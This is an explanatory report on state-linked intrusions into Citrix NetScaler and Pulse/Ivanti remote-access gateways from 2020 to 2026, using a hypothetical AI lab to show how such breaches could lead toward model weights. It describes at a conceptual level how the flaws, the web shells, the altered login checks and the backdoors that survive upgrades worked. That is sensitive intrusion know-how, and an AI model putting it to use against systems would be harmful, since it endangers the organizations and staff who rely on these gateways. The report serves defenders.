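# State exploitation of Citrix, Pulse Secure and Ivanti remote-access gateways, and what it means for protecting AI model weights

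## What a remote-access gateway does and what it holds

A remote-access gateway is an internet-facing machine that checks who a remote user is and relays that user's traffic to systems inside an organization's network. Companies, ministries and universities run gateways so that staff can work remotely without exposing every internal server to the internet. Many buy the gateway as an appliance, a closed physical or virtual unit whose operating system the customer can barely inspect.

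Since 2020, intruders have repeatedly broken into two families of gateway appliance, Citrix's NetScaler and Ivanti's Connect Secure (formerly Pulse Connect Secure), and investigators have linked many of the intrusions to states. Both products are common. The scanning company Censys counted around 42,000 internet-facing hosts running NetScaler products in late September 2026, according to Help Net Security's *NetScaler zero-day exploitation escalates into mass attacks (CVE-2026-88771)* (2026). Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research arm, found roughly 28,500 Ivanti gateways in 145 countries in January 2024. Neither count measures how many of those machines were open to attack.

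For an organization that trains frontier AI models, the gateway matters because it can be a route to the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who copies that file has the model. The weights normally sit deep inside the network, but researchers need access to them, and those working remotely often connect through a gateway.

### One login, step by step

A hypothetical AI company, called "the lab" from here on, has 500 researchers. Each uses a thin client, a machine that only displays a remote desktop. The lab has one gateway, which in this example is a NetScaler. It also runs a pool of virtual desktops, which are simulated computers running on servers in its data center, and a cluster that stores the weights.

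A researcher at home switches on her thin client, which opens an encrypted connection to the gateway's public address. The gateway presents a certificate to prove it belongs to the lab. All her traffic will travel through this one connection.

She then proves her identity by typing her password and touching a hardware key. This is multi-factor authentication, a login that requires a second proof besides the password. The gateway checks the password against the lab's directory service, the central register of staff accounts and their permissions, which is usually Microsoft's Active Directory. *Demystifying the Citrix XenApp logon, enumeration and launch steps* (2016), a practitioner's walk-through, describes this exchange and already treats a second factor as the minimum.

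If the check succeeds, the gateway issues a session token, a secret that her machine attaches to every later request. Until the token expires it stands in for both the password and the hardware key. (Intruders noticed this too, and stealing tokens has become a line of attack of its own.)

When she then requests a desktop, the gateway passes her request to an internal web portal, which Citrix calls StoreFront. The portal finds a server with a desktop for her and gives that server's internal address to a ticketing service, which returns a ticket. Her thin client receives the ticket and the gateway's public name, but not the server's address, as NetScaler's *Access Citrix Virtual Apps and Desktops resources with StoreFront* explains.

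In the last step, the thin client presents the ticket to the gateway. The gateway verifies it with the ticketing service, which returns the virtual desktop's internal address. The gateway then connects to the desktop and relays keystrokes to it and screen images back to the client. Citrix's *NetScaler Gateway, StoreFront and XenDesktop Integration Communication Workflow* describes this sequence message by message. From the virtual desktop, the researcher can open a connection to the weights cluster.

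Neither the thin client nor the gateway holds any weights at any point. But the encryption from her home ends at the gateway. *Citrix Gateway ICA Proxy*, another practitioner's guide, describes a setup in which the gateway decrypts the desktop traffic, inspects it and forwards it to the desktop unencrypted. Everything she types and sees on her screen therefore passes through the gateway in readable form. Hiding the server's address from users also does little against an intruder who controls the gateway, because the gateway receives the address.

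### What the gateway has to hold

The gateway can't do this job without access to a good deal of sensitive material.

| What it holds or handles | Why it needs it | What an intruder in control could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords in transit | To check them, and sometimes to pass them on to internal systems | Record them as staff log in |
| Live session tokens | To recognize users after login | Take over a session without a password or hardware key |
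| A directory service account | To look up users and their groups | Query the directory, or do more if the account has excessive rights |
| Certificates, private keys and signing keys | To prove its identity, decrypt traffic and vouch for users to other systems | Impersonate the gateway or, with some signing keys, forge logins elsewhere |
| Routes inward | To reach the portal, the directory and the desktops | Contact machines that nobody can reach from the internet |

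What a gateway handles depends partly on its configuration. In the single sign-on setting that NetScaler documents, for example, the gateway forwards the user's credentials to the internal portal so that the user doesn't have to type them twice. This means the gateway handles a reusable password rather than just a yes-or-no result from the directory.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2021) warned that attackers who breach a remote-access server can harvest credentials, hijack encrypted sessions, and read configurations and keys. In one group of Ivanti intrusions from January 2024, Unit 42 found that the intruders had copied out configuration data containing the names and credentials of users and accounts on the network.

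All 500 researchers at the lab log in through the same machine, so an intruder who recorded passwords there for one ordinary working day would collect most of them. How close this brings the intruder to the weights depends on the network behind the gateway. When the Dutch National Cyber Security Center warned about a NetScaler flaw in September 2026, it said that control of the gateway meant "direct access to the internal corporate network behind it", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Citrix NetScaler RCE zero-days exploited globally for weeks (CVE-2026-88771, CVE-2026-88772)* (2026). That fairly describes a network with few internal barriers. If the lab lets its gateway connect only to the portal, the directory and the desktop pool, the intruder can reach only those at first, and getting further depends on what the desktops and the stolen accounts can reach.

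### Why it faces the internet, and why its owner can barely look inside

A gateway has to accept connections from anywhere, because researchers work from homes, hotels and conferences whose network addresses the lab can't list in advance. It checks a user's identity only after the connection is made, so the code that sets up the encryption and runs the login page processes input from anyone on the internet. A serious flaw in that code may let an intruder in without a password.

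Citrix recommends that customers keep authentication switched on at the gateway, because without it requests from unidentified users go straight to servers on the internal network. Moving authentication further inside therefore does not solve the problem. Some device at the network's edge has to receive outside requests first, and NSA and CISA's *Selecting and Hardening Remote Access VPN Solutions* (2021) gives this position as the reason adversaries target VPN servers.

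The lab would install endpoint detection software on an ordinary server to watch running programs and changed files for signs of an intrusion, but it usually can't do so on a gateway appliance. The vendor locks the operating system, gives administrators a restricted management interface and supports only its own software. The vendor has sensible reasons for these restrictions (a faulty security program could cut off the whole staff at once), but they leave the lab dependent on whatever inspection tools the vendor provides.

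A clean result from those tools is weak evidence that a gateway hasn't been compromised. Integrity checkers compare the files on an appliance with the files that should be there, but US and allied agencies warned in February 2024 that intruders could deceive Ivanti's checker, according to Unit 42. Citrix published a detection script in September 2026 and acknowledged that its script "might fail to identify actual compromises", Help Net Security reported.

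### What a gateway is not

People often mix up the gateway with three neighboring pieces of equipment.

A firewall filters traffic by rules, such as which addresses may contact which services. A basic firewall does not log users in. The distinction is less clear in commercial products, since many firewalls include a remote-access gateway and NetScaler also offers firewall functions.

A virtual private network (VPN) client is a program on the user's computer that builds an encrypted tunnel to the gateway. The computer can then use internal mail servers and file shares much as if it were in the office.

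With a virtual desktop, the researcher's programs and open files are on a server at the lab, and the gateway only relays the session. The researcher's home machine can reach much less of the network than it could through a full tunnel, which helps if someone steals or infects the machine. It helps less against an intruder on the gateway itself, because both kinds of connection arrive there.

### The product names

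Citrix's NetScaler ADC (application delivery controller) manages and distributes traffic to an organization's applications, and its NetScaler Gateway provides remote access. The two products share software, so one flaw often affects both. Citrix called them Citrix ADC and Citrix Gateway for several years around 2020, then went back to the NetScaler name. Advisories from 2020 about "Citrix ADC" and from 2026 about "NetScaler ADC" therefore concern the same product line.

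Pulse Secure made Pulse Connect Secure. Ivanti bought the company in 2020 and later renamed the product Ivanti Connect Secure, so reports on the 2021 intrusions mostly use the Pulse name, while reports from 2024 onward use Ivanti's. Ivanti Policy Secure, a companion product that controls which devices may join a network, often appears in the same advisories.

Responsibility for patching a gateway depends on who runs it. Citrix upgrades the gateway services it operates in its own cloud, as TechCentral.ie noted in its coverage of the September 2026 flaws. Customers who run their own NetScaler, as the lab does, have to install the fixes themselves.

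### Flaws, CVE numbers and CISA's catalog

A zero-day is a flaw that someone exploits before the vendor has released a fix. Citrix released fixes for two zero-days on September 27, 2026. Investigators at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant traced exploitation of one back to at least early September, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected state-sponsored hackers exploited NetScaler zero-day since early September (CVE-2026-88772)* (2026). Customers had no fix to install during those weeks. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler Zero-Day Hits Appliances Patched Days Earlier* that within days of the release, intruders were using another zero-day against appliances that had all the new fixes.

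In the same intrusions, the intruders gained root access, the highest level of control on the operating system, which let them read any file and change any program. They then left web shells, which are small programs hidden on a web server that run commands an intruder sends. Because a gateway is a web server that talks to the whole internet, messages to a web shell are hard to pick out from normal visits, and some of the intruders disguised theirs as requests for images. Installing the vendor's fix closes the original hole but does not remove a web shell.

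Each publicly known flaw gets a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, such as CVE-2026-88772, from an authorized numbering body, which can be the vendor itself. The year in the number is a poor guide to when attacks took place. For example, CVE-2023-46805, an Ivanti flaw, became public in January 2024.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog lists flaws that intruders have used or tried to use. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* gives three conditions for an entry: the flaw has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence of exploitation, and there is a clear remedy such as an update. A failed attempt on a decoy machine counts as exploitation, but scanning for vulnerable machines or publishing a demonstration of an attack does not. An entry therefore shows that somebody made a real attempt to use the flaw, but not who did it or how many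 victims there were. CISA may add a flaw well after the first attack because it waits for both evidence and a remedy.

The catalog is legally binding only on US federal civilian agencies. A June 2026 directive gives them three days to fix the most serious flaws, which are those on publicly exposed machines that intruders already exploit, can exploit automatically and can use to take full control. It also requires agencies to check for earlier intrusions, as ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* explains. Agencies have 180 days to adopt the new deadlines, so the three-day limit was not yet mandatory when the September flaws appeared. A private AI company may follow the same timetable but doesn't have to.

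### Who did it, and how sure anyone is

Investigators rarely have direct evidence of who carried out an intrusion, so they group intrusions that share tools, servers, methods and choice of victims into a cluster and give it a label. Linking the cluster to a government is a further step, which investigators sometimes don't complete.

Mandiant gives a new cluster the prefix UNC, for "uncategorized", and a number. It gave some better-understood groups APT numbers, after "advanced persistent threat", which means a capable intruder who pursues a target over a long period. In July 2026 Google began replacing many of these labels with two-word names (Google Threat Intelligence Group, *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System*, 2026). The second word gives the group's origin or type, such as CASTLE for China and RELIC for Russia. UNC5221, a suspected Chinese espionage group that exploits internet-facing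 appliances, is now Armory Castle. In October, *China Espionage Actor Actively Targeting Critical BeyondTrust Flaw* (Coker, 2026) reported that the group was exploiting a new flaw in products from BeyondTrust, another maker of remote-access software.

Other companies use their own names for groups that may or may not be the same people. Google Threat Intelligence Group cautions that these names can rarely be matched exactly, because no two organizations observe the same set of intrusions. Adding up the groups named by different firms would therefore count some of them twice.

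Reports often attach a level of confidence to a judgment. US intelligence agencies use "high confidence" for judgments based on good information from several sources, "medium" (or "moderate") for those based on credible and plausible information that lacks enough corroboration, and "low" for those based on fragmentary or doubtful information. The levels describe the evidence, so a high-confidence judgment can still be wrong. Security companies use the same terms but don't always define them. Unit 42 uses "high", "moderate to high" and "moderate" in its account of the Ivanti intrusions without defining any of them. It attributes the intrusions to a "likely Chinese nation-state actor" because the methods resemble those in earlier China-linked cases, which is evidence, though other intruders can copy methods.

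The claim about September 2026 is weaker still. Mandiant's Charles Carmakal called the first intruders "suspected state-sponsored", but Help Net Security's account of his remarks doesn't include a country or a level of confidence. Past attacks give some reason to take the suspicion seriously. Satnam Narang of the security company Tenable told Help Net Security that advanced persistent threat groups accounted for roughly two-thirds of the activity by known groups against NetScaler over seven years, and ransomware gangs for the other third.

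An attribution also applies only to particular intrusions, since many attackers can use the same flaw. Ivanti disclosed its first two flaws on January 10, 2024, after weeks of targeted intrusions that looked like espionage. Working attack code became public on January 16, and criminals were soon using it to install cryptocurrency-mining software on gateways.

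## Running code before login: Citrix in 2020 and 2026

Pre-authentication code execution, which advisories usually call "unauthenticated remote code execution", lets an outsider run code of their choice on a gateway without logging in. NetScaler has had several such flaws, and two were exploited in campaigns more than six years apart. In early 2020, intruders used a flaw that Citrix had announced a month earlier, along with instructions for blocking it. In September 2026, however, intruders had been using a new flaw for more than three weeks before Citrix's customers had a fix to install.

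### Why a second factor doesn't help

The code that sets up the encryption and runs the login page has to handle data from strangers. If a mistake in that code lets a stranger run commands, the stranger doesn't need a password or a second factor. Giving all 500 of the lab's researchers the best hardware keys would not make the flaw any less serious.

The intruder also gains control of the gateway and everything on it, whereas a researcher who logs in gets only a desktop.

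Two kinds of mistake recur in the NetScaler cases. With unchecked input, the gateway uses text from a request as a file path or command without checking that it is harmless. With a memory overflow, the gateway copies incoming data into a block of memory too small to hold it, and the excess overwrites adjacent memory. Often this just crashes the program, but an attacker who can control what gets overwritten may be able to make the program run the attacker's own instructions. It is hard to tell in advance which overflows allow only a crash, and early assessments of NetScaler flaws have sometimes been too optimistic.

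### The flaw of December 2019

CVE-2019-19781 came from unchecked input in NetScaler's web portal. The portal includes small scripts that only logged-in staff should be able to reach, such as one that saves a user's bookmarks. The appliance decided whether to allow a request by looking at its file path, but it didn't properly handle paths that step back up through the folders. An outsider could therefore write a path that passed the check and still led to the script.

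The script then saved text from the outsider's request to a file. NetScaler treated that file as a page template, which can contain instructions as well as text, and ran the instructions when it built the page. The attack didn't depend on luck or timing, so an exploit that worked on one unprotected appliance would generally work on others.

Citrix disclosed the flaw on December 17, 2019, before it had a patch. As a workaround, it published a filtering rule that administrators could add by hand to make the appliance reject the suspicious paths. On January 10 and 11, 2020, two groups of researchers published working exploit code, and mass attacks followed. The scanning company Bad Packets counted about 25,000 vulnerable appliances that weekend. Citrix released its first patches on January 19 and the last on January 24.

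The flaw counts as a zero-day because attacks came before patches. It was an unusual one, since it was publicly known and owners who had added the rule in December were mostly safe. But in mid-January Citrix acknowledged that the rule didn't work on certain builds, and the Dutch National Cyber Security Center advised organizations to consider switching off their Citrix servers. Many Dutch public bodies did so, and the country's motoring association warned of extra traffic because so many people couldn't work from home.

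One group of intruders complicated the counts of vulnerable machines. FireEye, the security company that then owned Mandiant, reported in January 2020 that someone was breaking into NetScaler appliances, deleting other intruders' malware and blocking further use of the flaw, while keeping a back door that opened only with a secret key. FireEye called the intruder's program NOTROBIN. An appliance that resisted a test for the flaw that month might therefore have been protected by its owner or already compromised by this intruder.

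### APT41 and the other states that used it

APT41 is a Chinese group that investigators link both to state espionage and to crime for profit. FireEye reported in March 2020 that APT41 had tried to break into more than 75 FireEye customers between January 20 and March 11. The group used flaws in the Citrix appliances, Cisco routers, and Zoho's ManageEngine Desktop Central, a program for managing staff computers. The targets were in about 20 countries and in fields including banking, defense and higher education. FireEye called the campaign one of the broadest by a Chinese espionage group in recent years.

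APT41 began with a harmless command that showed only whether an appliance was vulnerable and what kind of system it ran. It sent this test only to Citrix devices, so FireEye concluded that the group already had a list of them. The group then paused for a period that overlapped with the Lunar New Year holiday. On February 1 it tried to make appliances download a second program. After another lull, it made a burst of Citrix attempts in late February. On March 8 it turned to a Zoho product, three days after a researcher published exploit code for that product, and breached at least five customers through it.

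The Citrix attempts seem to have gone much worse for the group. One of FireEye's investigators said the Citrix exploit appeared to have succeeded at only one target. The figure of 75 therefore counts organizations that APT41 attacked, and is a poor guide to how many it breached through Citrix. The success rate could have been higher outside FireEye's customer base, since organizations that pay a security company to watch their networks are also more likely to have followed Citrix's advice in December. But APT41 sent its first test one day after the first patches and more than a month after the workaround, so an organization that had applied the workaround promptly, on a build where it worked, was already protected from the exploit.

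Other governments' hackers used the same flaw that year. In July 2020, British, Canadian and US agencies reported that APT29, a group they attributed to Russian intelligence, had used it and other flaws against organizations developing COVID-19 vaccines. The group scanned specific internet addresses belonging to these organizations, then used publicly available exploits against the vulnerable services it found. This is probably the most relevant 2020 case for an AI lab, because the British agency judged it highly likely that the group wanted to steal research. In October, CISA and the FBI reported that a second Russian group had scanned for vulnerable Citrix services while targeting US state and local governments.

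In September 2020, CISA and the FBI listed the flaw among those used by hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security. That same month, US prosecutors unsealed charges against five Chinese nationals over intrusions attributed to APT41, a firmer form of attribution than most campaigns receive.

An Iranian group used it too. According to a malware analysis by CISA, the group targeted US organizations in information technology, government, healthcare, finance and insurance through known flaws in Pulse Secure, Citrix NetScaler and F5 products. Once inside, it installed web shells to keep its access. CISA examined 18 malicious files and identified three web shells, ChunkyTuna, Tiny and China Chopper. All three were publicly known and anyone could obtain them, so an investigator couldn't have told from them alone which country the intruders came from.

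### Crashes that turned out to be more

In 2023, another NetScaler flaw, CVE-2023-3519, let attackers run code before login. CISA's *Threat Actors Exploiting Citrix CVE-2023-3519 to Implant Webshells* (2023) describes intruders who decrypted a credential for the victim's directory service and used it to list users, computers, groups and links to other domains. They encrypted the results and disguised them as an image file on the appliance's web server, so that they could download the file with an ordinary web request.

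Attacks on the same flaw soon became widespread. In August 2023 the Dutch security company Fox-IT found 1,828 NetScaler appliances that still had a web shell on them, although their owners had already patched 1,248 of them. A check of the software version alone would therefore have missed about two-thirds of the compromised appliances.

Citrix disclosed CVE-2025-6543 on June 25, 2025, describing it as a memory overflow that could lead to "unintended control flow" and denial of service, which stops the appliance from working. The Dutch National Cyber Security Center later found that intruders had been using the flaw since at least early May to break into several critical organizations in the Netherlands. The intruders installed web shells and erased their traces. The center attributed the attacks to one or more actors with advanced methods but didn't name a state. Two months after disclosing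 CVE-2025-6543, Citrix fixed another overflow that attackers were already exploiting, CVE-2025-7775, and this time it said from the start that the flaw could allow code execution.

A clearer case of an underestimated flaw came in the summer of 2026. NCSC New Zealand's *Multiple vulnerabilities affecting Citrix NetScaler ADC and NetScaler Gateway products* (2026), an alert dated July 2, listed CVE-2026-8452 as a memory overflow. Citrix had found the flaw in internal testing, described its effect as denial of service and had seen no attacks. Researchers at watchTowr Labs, a company that studies flaws in internet-facing products, then analyzed the patch and found that an attacker could use the flaw to run code without logging in. They published their analysis and working exploit code on August 14, and attackers soon began using the flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Previously patched Citrix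 NetScaler flaw exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-8452)*.

According to OODA Loop's *Recent Citrix NetScaler Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild*, attackers installed web shells and ran commands to explore the appliances, and CISA added the flaw to its catalog on August 26 with a deadline of August 29. Citrix's advisory still didn't mention any attacks when SecurityWeek covered the case.

An administrator who read "denial of service" in early July might reasonably have put off the upgrade, since upgrading a gateway also causes an outage. The exploit code appeared about six weeks later. Its publication helped attackers, but it also showed that the flaw was more serious than the description had suggested. Without it, some owners would have kept waiting.

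### Two zero-days in September 2026

Intruders were exploiting an unannounced flaw, CVE-2026-88772, within days of CISA's August deadline, if not before it. Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs, drawing on research by Google and Mandiant, dated the first known use to September 3 at the latest, according to SC Media. In *Mass exploitation of Citrix NetScaler*, Jones (2026) wrote on September 30 that the attacks went back more than a month, which would put the start in August. Investigators can date only the traces they find, so September 3 is best read as the latest possible start.

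Some owners heard of the attacks through private warnings and rumors before Citrix released patches. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont said that European government sources had been warning organizations privately all that week. On Thursday, September 24, an attacker tried a zero-day exploit on a decoy NetScaler run by GreyNoise, a company that uses decoys to study attacks. The attempt failed but showed that the attacker planned to gain administrator access, hide a web shell behind the address of a fake stylesheet, clean up the logs and restart the server. On Friday, rumors appeared on the discussion site Reddit, posted by or traced to IT suppliers who had apparently heard from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center. Citrix published patches for eight flaws on Sunday, September 27, and confirmed that attackers had exploited two of them, Help Net Security reported. CISA gave federal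 civilian agencies until Wednesday to fix those two and told them to look for signs of earlier break-ins.

Both flaws allow code execution before login, and an attacker needs only one of them.

| | CVE-2026-88771 | CVE-2026-88772 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of mistake | Unchecked input that leads the appliance to run commands | Memory overflow |
| Appliances at risk | Any in the default configuration | Those with DTLS switched on |
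| Published research soon after the patches | Analysis and working exploit code | Analysis and a tool for testing one's own appliances |

DTLS (Datagram Transport Layer Security) is a form of encryption suited to traffic that has to arrive quickly, such as the display of a remote desktop. It is on by default on NetScaler's virtual VPN servers, which give remote users their access. The lab's gateway, which relays remote desktops, would therefore very likely have been open to both flaws.

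An attack on CVE-2026-88772 happens before the login page loads, while the attacker's machine and the appliance are still agreeing on encryption. Google's investigators believe that the attacker sends malformed pieces of these opening messages, which overflow a block of memory in the program that processes all of the appliance's traffic. The program crashes, and the attacker's instructions run with root access. According to Help Net Security, the investigators inferred this from records of the intrusions because they didn't have the exploit itself.

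### WHIPSHOT and SLAPSHOT

When Google and Mandiant published Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Defending Against Active Exploitation of Citrix NetScaler ADC and Gateway Appliances* (2026) on September 29, they knew of dozens of affected organizations in North America and Europe. These organizations were in government, financial services, education, telecommunications, and legal and professional services.

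According to SC Media, in some of the intrusions the attackers first installed a small web shell that changed the settings of the appliance's web server so that certain harmless-looking file types would run as programs. They could then place a larger web shell, WHIPSHOT, among the gateway's own files, disguised as a software package. WHIPSHOT receives commands through the headers of web requests, technical lines that are sent with every page visit and that few people read. It returns a fake "page not found" message, so an administrator who saw the exchange would probably take it for a broken link.

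WHIPSHOT passes the orders to a second program on the same appliance, SLAPSHOT, which relays the intruder's traffic into the internal network. At the lab, a connection through SLAPSHOT would reach the desktop pool from the gateway's address, which the desktops routinely accept connections from. Calderone says Google and Mandiant confirmed that in at least one intrusion, the intruders moved to other machines and stole credentials. This does not show how many of the other victims lost anything beyond the gateway.

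The intruders also tried to hide their traces. Beaumont said that each compromised appliance had a unique web shell and that the intruders had run commands to delete evidence. He pointed out that Citrix's detection script depends on the appliance's logs, which the appliance routinely overwrites, so the relevant entries had probably gone after several weeks. The Dutch center advised owners to copy the appliance's memory and at least a month of logs before installing the update. Owners who patched immediately, as they were being urged to, could have destroyed the best evidence of whether anyone had got in.

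### From dozens of targets to everyone

The attacks became indiscriminate after watchTowr published its analysis of CVE-2026-88771 with working exploit code. Lupovis, another company that runs decoy machines, recorded attacks within minutes. Help Net Security reported that the attackers were trying every NetScaler they could find on the internet, and most were still vulnerable. Beaumont checked the software versions of exposed appliances shortly after the patches came out and found that fewer than 10% had them.

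If that share also held for the roughly 42,000 hosts that Censys counted, at least 37,000 were unpatched when the mass attacks began. This estimate is rough because Beaumont and Censys may not have counted the same machines. About a third of the hosts were in the United States and 13% in Germany. Around one in six ran in Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Renting servers from a large provider doesn't by itself solve this problem, because the customer still runs the NetScaler software and has to patch it.

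Nobody has a complete count of victims either. Beaumont was tracking more than 100 organizations, while Google and Mandiant spoke of dozens, and it is unclear how much the two lists overlap. Counts of attacks are even less reliable, because some of the traffic after a disclosure comes from automated vulnerability scanners and researchers seeking bug bounties, as Justin Moore of the security company Arctic Wolf told SC Media.

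Governments and security companies had urged owners to disable their systems, and many did so without waiting to find out. In *Assume compromise*, Whittaker (2026) described organizations around the world taking NetScaler servers out of service, causing outages. The same had happened in the Netherlands in January 2020, on a smaller scale. If the lab had switched off its only gateway, it would have locked out all 500 researchers. To act before the patches came out, it would have had to make that decision based on a rumor.

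Publishing exploit code for CVE-2026-88771 is harder to justify than watchTowr's publication of code for CVE-2026-8452 in August. By then, the fix for CVE-2026-8452 had been available for about six weeks, and owners had had reason to think it unimportant. In September, Citrix had already confirmed that attackers were using CVE-2026-88771, and the Dutch center had warned that it gave them full control of the gateway. Few owners needed further convincing, and they had had days at most to act. Publication can still be defended, since defenders used the technical details to search for intrusions that Citrix's own script could miss. The mass attacks might also have happened anyway, because anyone with enough skill can compare the old software with the new and work out what the patch repairs, though publication made that skill unnecessary.

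### New holes in the repaired versions

About a week after the quickest owners patched, appliances with all the September fixes began to crash and restart. On October 3 Citrix disclosed the cause, another memory overflow, CVE-2026-88779. It affects gateways that use SAML, a standard that lets one system confirm a user's identity to another. Citrix judged that the flaw affects only whether the service stays up. Help Net Security's *CISA flags new exploited NetScaler flaw as attackers crash appliances (CVE-2026-88779)* (2026) reports that attackers also seemed to be trying to make appliances fetch and run a script that installs web shells, but that it was unclear whether anyone could run code this way.

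Researchers at watchTowr, who had reproduced the crash, reportedly suspected that attackers were deliberately causing it to speed up their use of CVE-2026-88771. That explanation works only for appliances without the September patch, and some of those that crashed had it. After CVE-2026-8452, owners have little reason to rely on an initial description of an overflow as only a crash.

A few days later Citrix announced CVE-2026-107406, a critical memory overflow in the builds that had fixed the September flaws. It can lead to code execution and, on those builds, affects appliances that act as a SAML identity provider, the system that vouches for users to other services. According to iTnews' *NetScaler builds that fixed zero-days carry critical flaw, too*, the bulletin was Citrix's third security bulletin in under two weeks, and the flaw was the fourth related to SAML in NetScaler since March.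 Citrix knew of no attacks on it, and its severity rating suggests it is difficult to exploit.

If the lab's gateway confirmed researchers' identities to other systems in this way, the lab would have had to upgrade it three times in less than two weeks. Each time, it would have had to choose between rushing a change to the machine everyone depends on and staying exposed for another few days.

### Who was behind the first intrusions

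The firmest public statement about the September intruders is still from Mandiant's Charles Carmakal, who suspected a state but did not name one. Before the patches came out, Beaumont had judged the attackers "probably nation state aligned" because they were well resourced and seemed interested in espionage. Calderone called WHIPSHOT and SLAPSHOT purpose-built espionage tools. These opinions all rest on much the same observations about the attackers' patience, custom tools and choice of victims, so they don't independently confirm one another.

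Carmakal's statement also covers only the early, targeted use of CVE-2026-88772. Some experts quoted by SC Media think separate groups with different aims were using the two flaws, but Help Net Security describes the initial attackers as having exploited both. The question matters to anyone who finds a web shell from September, because almost anybody could have broken in through CVE-2026-88771 once the exploit code was public.

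Armory Castle would be an obvious suspect in the NetScaler intrusions, because the dates and methods of its known activity fit them well. In November 2026, Google reported that this suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting an unknown flaw in vCenter, VMware's program for managing virtual machines, since at least early September. The group used two zero-days and several sets of custom malware in that campaign, and it has specialized in zero-days in internet-facing appliances since 2023.

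Those are the only links, though. According to Help Net Security's *VMware vCenter zero-day exploited for months before patch (CVE-2026-123890)* (2026), Armory Castle got in through a BeyondTrust remote-support product in the intrusion that Google described in detail, and the tools Google named there, BONESAW and SAWSNAKE, are not the ones from the NetScaler cases. Google investigated both campaigns and is better placed than anyone to connect them, but it doesn't seem to have done so publicly. By late November 2026, no investigator appears to have named a group or a country for the NetScaler intrusions.

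## Changing how the gateway checks passwords: Pulse Secure in 2021

In 2020 and 2021, intruders on Pulse Connect Secure appliances added web shells and also changed existing programs, including the code that decides whether a login is valid. An appliance altered this way could record staff passwords or accept a secret password the intruders had chosen. *Check Your Pulse*, an April 2021 Mandiant report (Perez, Jones and colleagues, 2021), described the method publicly.

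### A stolen password and an altered check

Suppose an intruder steals the password of one of the lab's 500 researchers. The intruder can try to log in as her, but the gateway also requires her hardware key. Once she changes her password, the stolen one no longer works.

Neither defense works if the intruder has altered the program that checks passwords. The intruder types the secret password and the program accepts it, whatever the real password is. This would still work if all 500 researchers changed their passwords the next morning. The researchers probably wouldn't notice anything, because their own logins would work as before.

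The two kinds of attack often go together, since a program that handles every password is an excellent place to steal them. An owner who changes the stolen passwords but doesn't replace the altered program with clean software, or does the reverse, leaves the intruder a way back in.

### How the intruders got in

Early in 2021, Mandiant investigated intrusions at defense, government and financial organizations around the world. In each one, it traced the earliest evidence of the intruder to network addresses that belonged to a Pulse appliance.

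The intruders used four flaws. CVE-2019-11510 lets an outsider read files on the appliance without logging in. CVE-2020-8243 and CVE-2020-8260 let someone who has already logged in to the administration pages run code. *Ivanti Pulse Connect Secure Code Execution Vulnerability*, thrunt's copy of CISA's catalog entry, describes CVE-2020-8243 this way. An intruder could therefore have used the 2019 flaw to find an administrator's password, then logged in with it and used a 2020 flaw to run code. All three had fixes by the end of 2020.

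The fourth flaw, CVE-2021-22893, was a zero-day that let an outsider bypass the login. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pulse Secure Patches Critical Zero-Day Flaw* gives its severity score as 10.0, the maximum. Ivanti published a workaround when the flaw became public on April 20, 2021, and a patch on May 3. Perez, Jones and colleagues (2021) confirmed in a second report that May, *Re-Checking Your Pulse*, that intruders had used the flaw against appliances with every available fix installed.

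CISA's *Exploitation of Pulse Connect Secure Vulnerabilities* (2021) dates the first compromises to June 2020 or earlier. It is unclear for how much of that period the intruders were using the zero-day. In many cases Mandiant couldn't tell how or when they had got in, because they had deleted logs or a later upgrade had destroyed the evidence.

### What SLOWPULSE changed

Mandiant had found 12 families of malware on Pulse appliances by April 2021 and 16 by late May. They included web shells, password recorders and tools for cleaning logs. SLOWPULSE was the family that altered the login check.

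One of the appliance's program files contains the routines that send a username and password to a login server and act on its response. The intruders wrote small pieces of code into unused gaps in that file and diverted the login routines through that code. In the versions that used a secret password, the added code compared each password with the secret one. It made the login succeed if they matched and did nothing if they differed.

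Mandiant found four versions of SLOWPULSE. The last column below shows what a separate login server would have recorded, which is partly an inference from how each version worked.

| Login method | What the altered code did | Record on the separate server |
|---|---|---|
| LDAP, for checking a password against a directory, and RADIUS, for asking a login server, here with a second factor | Asked the server as usual, then replaced its refusal with an acceptance if the password was the secret one | A failed login |
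| ACE, the protocol for RSA's code-generating tokens | Skipped the server and reported success if the password was the secret one | None |
| ACE | Saved the username and password of each person logging in, then carried on as normal | An ordinary login |
| A second login step run by the gateway | Skipped the step and reported success | None for that step |

Mandiant was less sure about the version that skipped the second login step, which it said might be a way around two-factor authentication. Its investigators found the tools for making and undoing the change, but never recovered the altered file because the intruders had restored the original after use. This version affected every login rather than only those with the secret password, so staff might have noticed that the second step was missing. That may be why the intruders didn't leave it in place.

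Other tools collected passwords without changing how the gateway checked them. RADIALPULSE altered a login page to save what people typed, and PACEMAKER read usernames and passwords from the memory of a running program. The intruders then used the stolen logins to move through the victims' networks as if they were staff. Perez and colleagues found that they also used stolen credentials to sign in to Microsoft 365, an online office service. Repairing the gateway would not have stopped those sign-ins.

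Security software inside the network had little to detect. According to the same report, the intruders relied entirely on the Pulse appliances to keep their access and left no back doors on internal Windows or Linux machines. CISA found that they also routed their connections through hijacked home routers and storage devices in the victim's own country. Anyone reading the gateway's logs would have seen what looked like employees working from home.

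### Why upgrading didn't remove them

Upgrading the appliance did not remove the altered code, even though an upgrade replaces the software, because the old, compromised system installs the new one.

When an administrator starts an upgrade, a Pulse appliance unpacks the new software into a temporary area, prepares it and restarts into it. The intruders altered a program that runs during preparation so that it added a web shell to the new software before the restart. The administrator would have seen a successful upgrade and the right version number.

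On some appliances, the intruders altered a standard system utility that the upgrade procedure also uses. When the procedure ran the utility, it reinstalled the web shell and hid SLOWPULSE from an older file-checking script. Another tool, QUIETPULSE, checked every two minutes for an unpacked upgrade and copied itself into it. It also changed an integrity check in the new software so that a failure would count as a pass.

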